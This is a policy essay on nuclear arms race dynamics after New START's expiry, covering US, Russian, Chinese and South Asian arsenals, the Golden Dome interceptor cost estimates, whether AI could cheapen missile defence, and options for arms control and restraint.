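| Where the warheads would go | United States could add | Russia could add |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 bombs and cruise missiles | hundreds |

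American bombers would be the fastest to load, taking days or weeks. Submarines would have to return to port one at a time, which would take many months, and adding warheads to some land-based missiles would take years. Together, the submarine and land-based missiles would gain 800 to 900 warheads, enough to aim two at every Chinese silo without taking any away from Russian targets.

It is unclear how far Washington has gone. Five days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. But TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing*, which summarises a New York Times report from the same week, describes reopening disabled launch tubes only as a possibility. Semafor's report was probably premature, because Congress had provided money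 for that work only from March.

Russia says it is no longer bound by New START's limits and is free to choose its next steps. In July its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use spare nuclear capacity, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). His claim has some basis, since Thomas DiNanno, the US official in charge of arms control, said in February that the country retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that the president could order into use, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. But Russia has similar spare capacity and stopped inspections first.

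Extra American warheads meant for China could also hit Russia, so Moscow has reason to respond even if it believes Washington about their purpose. China refuses to discuss limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In July 2026 it carried out only its third missile test in the Pacific since the 1980s. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

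### China, India and Pakistan

China is expanding its arsenal mainly with the United States in mind, but India has to plan for the same missiles. Richa Sharma, an Indian analyst cited by Asia Times, worries that multiple warheads, better surveillance and anti-satellite weapons could make China more confident of destroying India's forces before they can retaliate. India's longer-range missiles, multiple warheads and submarines are partly a response to China, but India could also use many of them against Pakistan.

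Each successive reaction has been smaller. China has added about 330 warheads since late 2019, while India has added 50 to 60 since 2018 and Pakistan 20 to 30. India also relies on conventional forces to resist China along their disputed border. Pakistan is developing conventional missiles, cyber tools, electronic warfare and AI to manage a conflict without relying only on nuclear threats.

The timing fits a chain reaction only loosely, and India and Pakistan have their own reasons to arm. India's attack on Pakistani bases in May 2025 gave Pakistan a more direct reason to fear for its weapons than China's buildup did. If Pakistan's stockpile starts growing again, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth traces back to China's buildup.

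### How automatic is the reaction?

Recent American behaviour does not fit the frequent description of arms races as automatic, with every weapon on one side leading to another on the other. Pranay Vaddi, a White House official, warned in June 2024 that the country might soon need more deployed warheads, but the Biden administration's nuclear guidance that year did not order an increase. The American stockpile stood at about 3,700 warheads in both January 2025 and January 2026, although China's had more than doubled since 2019.

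One reason is that the United States had warheads to spare. During Barack Obama's second term, officials concluded that they could meet their main targeting goals with about a third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed. Another is that a build-up would be difficult. The new Columbia-class submarines will have fewer missile tubes than the ones they replace, and the United States could not field missiles or bombers beyond those already planned until the mid-to-late 2030s. Deploying reserve warheads would also leave fewer as insurance against a fault in one type of weapon.

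China has not reacted automatically either. Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025, but China added only about 20 warheads that year, fewer than in each of the years before. This is weak evidence, since factories and missile crews cannot respond within months, but it suggests that any reaction depends on what leaders decide and what they can build.

### Golden Dome as a response and a cause

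The Golden Dome missile shield is partly a response to larger arsenals in China, Russia and North Korea. If its orbiting interceptors could hit missiles while their engines were still burning, the shield could cancel much of what China gained by building silos. But a state that already fears losing most of its missiles on the ground would then expect to lose more in flight, and have another reason to build more warheads.

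Stein and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how many interceptors this would take. An interceptor's range is its speed multiplied by the time available. Suppose it flies at 4 kilometres a second, a Chinese missile burns for 190 seconds, and detecting the launch and releasing the interceptor take 30 seconds. The interceptor has 160 seconds and can travel 640 kilometres. Because interceptors in orbit keep moving around the Earth, the United States would need about 250 to have one within range of a given silo field at all times. To stop missiles fired together from all 110 silos at Hami, the densest field, it would need about 27,000, more than twice the number of Starlink satellites.

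China could make interception much harder by building missiles that burn faster. If they burned for 100 seconds, an interceptor would have only 70 seconds to reach one and could travel 280 kilometres in that time. The United States would need about 1,200 interceptors for each missile instead of 250. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that such a missile would be only about 5 percent heavier than a slower-burning one.

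The Soviet Union worked out a similar approach, which officials called an "asymmetric response", when Reagan proposed a missile shield in the 1980s. Instead of building their own shield, they planned to make their missiles harder to stop and to attack the American shield directly. Chinese officials later said they would do the same. In 2017, Russia tested an arrangement that gives each warhead its own small rocket, so an interceptor that arrives late destroys only one warhead.

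Attacks on the shield are more dangerous than changes to missiles, because they could begin before a nuclear war. Russia and China have tested missiles that destroy satellites, and Russia already uses lasers to blind satellites that might see its mobile launchers. American officials say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it wants to be able to attack satellites. A shield meant to make the United States safer could therefore lead its rivals to build more missiles and give them a reason to fight in space.

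### Can the weaker state afford to keep up?

The cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of cancelling a weapon with the cost of adding it, has usually favoured the retaliating state. That state needs only a few weapons to get through, so the attacker has to stop almost all of them. Decoys and empty silos also cost much less than the interceptors and warheads the attacker uses on them.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that AI could reverse the ratio by the mid-2030s. His reasoning has four steps:

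1. The weapons needed to disarm a nuclear state are possible to build, but have been too expensive to build in sufficient numbers.
2. Most of their cost is for intellectual work, such as design, testing and paperwork.
3. A country with much better AI could automate that work and make its weapons about ten times cheaper, while its rival's costs stayed the same.
4. The leader could then cancel each new missile for less than the rival paid for it, so the rival would fall further behind the longer it raced.

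In a longer version, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors could cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. At present prices, they would cost about $550 billion, or $5.5 million each. That includes $1.3 million for the interceptor itself, a figure Stein and colleagues use but consider unrealistically low. The other $4.2 million is for launch, based on SpaceX's price of about $4,200 per kilogram and Pimpale's assumption that an interceptor weighs a tonne.

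The next table combines these prices with the Hami calculation to show what the United States would pay to cover one more Chinese missile. In the last column, a first strike has already destroyed nine of every ten silos, so the shield needs only a tenth as many interceptors.

| Price and missile | Interceptors per missile | Cost if every missile survives | Cost per missile built if one in ten survives |
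|---|---|---|---|
| Present prices, 190-second burn | 250 | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| Pimpale's prices, 190-second burn | 250 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Pimpale's prices, 100-second burn | 1,200 | $240 million | $24 million |

Pimpale puts the cost of a silo for an American interceptor at about $21 million, most of it for manual labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. China would have to pay for both a silo and the missile inside it. If a Chinese silo cost about as much as an American one, then at Pimpale's prices the United States could counter a slow-burning missile for less than China paid to add it, even after paying for the warheads aimed at the silo. With faster-burning missiles, the two sides would spend roughly similar amounts.

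So the ratio could reverse only if the first strike worked well, interceptors became extremely cheap and the attacked state did not improve its missiles. The last column also shows why better tracking with AI matters so much. An attacker that destroys more weapons on the ground has fewer left to intercept, so its missile defence costs less too.

### Would AI make weapons that cheap?

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales took 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching the rockets took the remaining 31 to 51 percent. Even if AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. To make a rocket ten times cheaper, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80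 percent.

They might fall that far, because a component's price includes its supplier's design and testing costs. A star tracker, a camera that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Mass production would also spread the cost of each design over more units. But Pimpale admits that much of what experienced factory workers know has never been written down. AI cannot easily learn it from documents.

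AI looks more likely to automate engineering itself than it did when Pimpale wrote. He expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that public models could already complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. But designing a rocket still requires physical tests. Once AI can design parts faster than engineers can test them, speeding up design further will not help much.

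Launch capacity is another bottleneck. A hundred thousand interceptors weighing a tonne each would fill about 5,700 of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets. Stein and colleagues expect about a fifth of such a constellation to fail or fall out of orbit each year, so replacements would fill another 1,100 rockets annually. Pimpale assumes that SpaceX's much larger Starship will cut the price of a launch to about $100 a kilogram, which is plausible but depends more on reusing rockets than on AI.

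The shield would also take three to five years to build, and rivals would see it going up. They already know how to make missiles, and could use that time to build more or to develop anti-satellite weapons. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that destroying an undefended interceptor in orbit would cost about a fortieth as much as putting it there. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. If AI made satellites cheaper, it could also make the missiles that destroy them cheaper.

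### The defender's own AI

Pimpale's argument works only if the defender's costs stay high, so much depends on which country is defending. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that expects much faster AI progress than Pimpale does, still doubts that the United States could disarm China. China has its own AI industry and a larger manufacturing base than the United States, so it could automate its factories and improve its missiles while the United States was building a shield.

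Pimpale thinks Russia is in a worse position because it has a large arsenal but hardly any AI industry, and assumes it would rely on freely downloadable models several years behind the best ones. That gap looks too wide, since the best downloadable models are now only months behind the leading ones. Russia would still need chips to run them and factories to build what they design. But it does not need to match every American invention, because it could already overwhelm a much larger missile shield than anyone has built.

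Smaller nuclear states are much more exposed. North Korea can make enough material for 7 to 18 warheads a year, so it might add 35 to 90 during a five-year American construction programme. If it built a launcher for each and a tenth survived, it would gain four to nine missiles to retaliate with. That might deter an American president, but it would leave little margin against further improvements in tracking or missile defence. Nets, tunnels and decoys would probably give North Korea more protection for its money.

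### Why some races stop

Whether a race ends depends on what each side wants. Suppose A only wants to be able to retaliate and keeps enough submarines at sea to do so. If B builds 125 missiles so that ten will arrive, A's submarines are still safe, so A has no reason to respond, and both sides are secure enough to stop building.

Suppose A also wants to limit the damage it would suffer, and will accept no more than two warheads landing. If B has 125 missiles, A has to cut the share that survive from 10 to 2 percent. B then needs 625 missiles to land ten warheads, so A has to cut the share to 0.4 percent, and B then needs 3,125. Because B wants ten warheads to land and A will accept no more than two, the race can end only if one side gives up its goal or runs out of money.

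American policy is somewhere between these cases, since it seeks to limit damage only as far as practicable. Pimpale argues that previous arms races often ended because both sides found them too expensive. If AI made the race cheap for the leading state but ruinously expensive for the weaker one, the leader would have less reason to stop. The weaker state might stop first, but it could also choose a more dangerous way to retaliate, such as launching on warning or using weapons that spread fallout across many countries.

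If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, no numbers would satisfy both unless China had none. The United States can avoid this problem because it does not need to match its rivals warhead for warhead to retaliate. Avoiding it becomes harder if the United States insists on being able to attack both arsenals.

### Equal cuts can make both sides less safe

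The usual remedy for an arms race is a treaty that cuts both sides' warheads equally. Press argues that this worked in the Cold War because only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened silos, so each cut reduced the attacker's weapons along with its targets. Conventional missiles can now destroy some silos, and a treaty that covers only nuclear weapons does not limit them.

Suppose A and B each have 200 missiles in silos, each carrying one warhead. Each missile A fires has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. The table shows how many of B's missiles would survive if A fired all of its missiles, first with 200 on each side and then with 100.

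| A's weapons | B's survivors with 200 missiles each | B's survivors with 100 missiles each |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles only | 40 | 20 |
| Nuclear missiles and 200 equally effective conventional ones | 8 | about 1 |

A can aim only one nuclear weapon at each silo before and after the cuts, but adding conventional missiles raises the total to two weapons per silo before the cuts and three afterwards. If B also had such missiles, A would be in equal danger. Lieber and Press, in their Belfer Center brief, expect countries that lag in conventional technology to resist treaties requiring such cuts. This is one reason to doubt that China would accept deep equal cuts even if its arsenal were as large as America's.

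Their argument counts against cuts that ignore other weapons, but not against all limits. A ceiling on warheads can still prevent a build-up, as New START did, and larger states could cut warheads while keeping plenty of silos and submarines. Lieber and Press are more pessimistic. They think the United States will keep improving its sensors, precision missiles and missile defences for conventional wars, whatever happens to nuclear arsenals, so a nuclear arms race is "nearly inevitable".

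### Limiting missile defences

The best precedent for limiting something other than warheads is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site, and two years later they reduced the limit to one site each. Each side could verify the other's compliance with satellites, because the interceptors needed large radars that were hard to hide.

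The United States agreed partly because it had already lost confidence in a nationwide defence. In the 1960s it had planned Nike-X, which would have placed short-range interceptors around its cities. The system would have been extremely expensive, and the Soviet Union could have responded with more missiles. In 1967 the Johnson administration replaced it with a thinner system of 672 interceptors, which later administrations reduced to a defence of missile silos. In 1975 Congress voted to stop funding the only finished site, which had become fully operational that year.

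The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reassured both sides that their missiles would get through, though it did not stop either from adding warheads to them. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. A new treaty would face the same difficulty, since a shield large enough to stop a few North Korean missiles might also stop the few that China had left after a first strike.

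A limit on interceptors in orbit would be more practical than a limit on all missile defences, and China and Russia would gain the most from it. They could count thousands of satellites fairly easily, although a few disguised as something else would be harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Washington could offer to give up the most ambitious parts of Golden Dome in return for Chinese concessions. If China agreed to stop at 1,000 warheads, the United States would have less reason to deploy more of its own, and would avoid paying for a shield that its rivals could probably defeat.

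That would be a good bargain for both sides if Stein and colleagues are right about the cost. It would look much worse to an American president who believed Pimpale's forecast, because the United States might have a working shield if it waited a few years. Trump has also made Golden Dome one of his main defence projects. The best time to negotiate the limit is therefore before anyone knows whether AI will make interceptors cheap.

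### Limiting satellites and submarine hunting

Limits on tracking would help a vulnerable state more directly, but they are much harder to design. A radar satellite that can follow missile launchers can also follow tanks, ships and floods. Counting satellites would not reveal how well software analysed their images, and a government could buy images from private companies. The leading country would also give up a tool it wants for every war and get little in return.

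Arms control also depends on good satellites. American, Russian and Chinese inspectors are unlikely to visit each other's bases soon, so the Federation of American Scientists proposes that countries use satellites to count missiles and bombers instead. A state with hidden launchers might fear that this would help an enemy target them. It could reduce that risk by bringing its launchers into the open at agreed times and then hiding them again, so that the other side could count them without tracking them continuously.

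Countries could also agree to keep submarine hunters out of the waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol. Russia and China would gain most, because the United States is best at finding submarines. But the United States would have to give up access to waters where it might need to fight, and nobody could easily verify that a quiet submarine or underwater drone had stayed away. An American president might agree to keep some forces at a distance during a crisis, when an accidental attack on a missile submarine could start a nuclear war, but would be much less likely to accept a permanent ban.

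Pimpale suggests that AI could help verify a broader treaty covering satellites, interceptors and the computing power used for military research. An AI inspector could examine a secret factory, report whether it complied and then have its memory erased. This would let inspectors see more without learning secrets, but the weaker country would have to trust software it might not understand. The leading country could also promise to hand over some military technology if it cheated, though that technology could be out of date by then.

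Even with perfect inspections, the leading country would have to want the agreement. Pimpale expects it to demand a lot, such as minerals, trade concessions or claims in space, because it could expect a better deal by waiting. The weaker country might refuse those terms and keep building warheads, even if its position would be worse later.

### Restraint without a treaty

Governments can also limit their arsenals without signing an agreement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) says that American and Russian negotiators reportedly had a handshake deal in February to do nothing drastic for six months. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told senators that keeping the old limits for another year would give the United States time to negotiate. Both countries would benefit, since each could otherwise deploy hundreds more warheads. Each could use its own satellites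 to watch for a large change, but probably not a small one. Still, American intelligence suspected in 2024 that Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit, even without inspectors there.

American critics object that such restraint ignores China. Their objection is a good reason not to accept the old limits permanently, but a weaker reason to reject them for a year. China's 620 warheads are still far fewer than America's 3,700, and the United States could load more warheads if China kept building. The Atlantic Council adds that an American build-up would give Washington no extra bargaining power in the near term, because most of the build-up would take too long.

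Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks countries might also cooperate by agreeing on rules for AI in nuclear forces, even while treaties on warheads are stuck. Daryl Kimball proposes some in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), including a binding promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear war. The leading country would lose little by accepting such rules, because it does not want an accidental war either. But outsiders would struggle to check the software, and the rules would not stop countries from using AI to find missiles.

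Sharing basic information could do more to slow a build-up. A government that plans for the worst case may build far more warheads than it needs, and part of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how many missiles, warheads and interceptors its rival plans to have. Regular notifications and production forecasts would reduce that uncertainty without revealing where any weapon is hidden. They would do less to ease the fear that a rival has secretly improved its software. China would also have to give up some of the secrecy that protected its small arsenal for decades, and it has less reason to do so while the United States is building a missile shield and considering more warheads.
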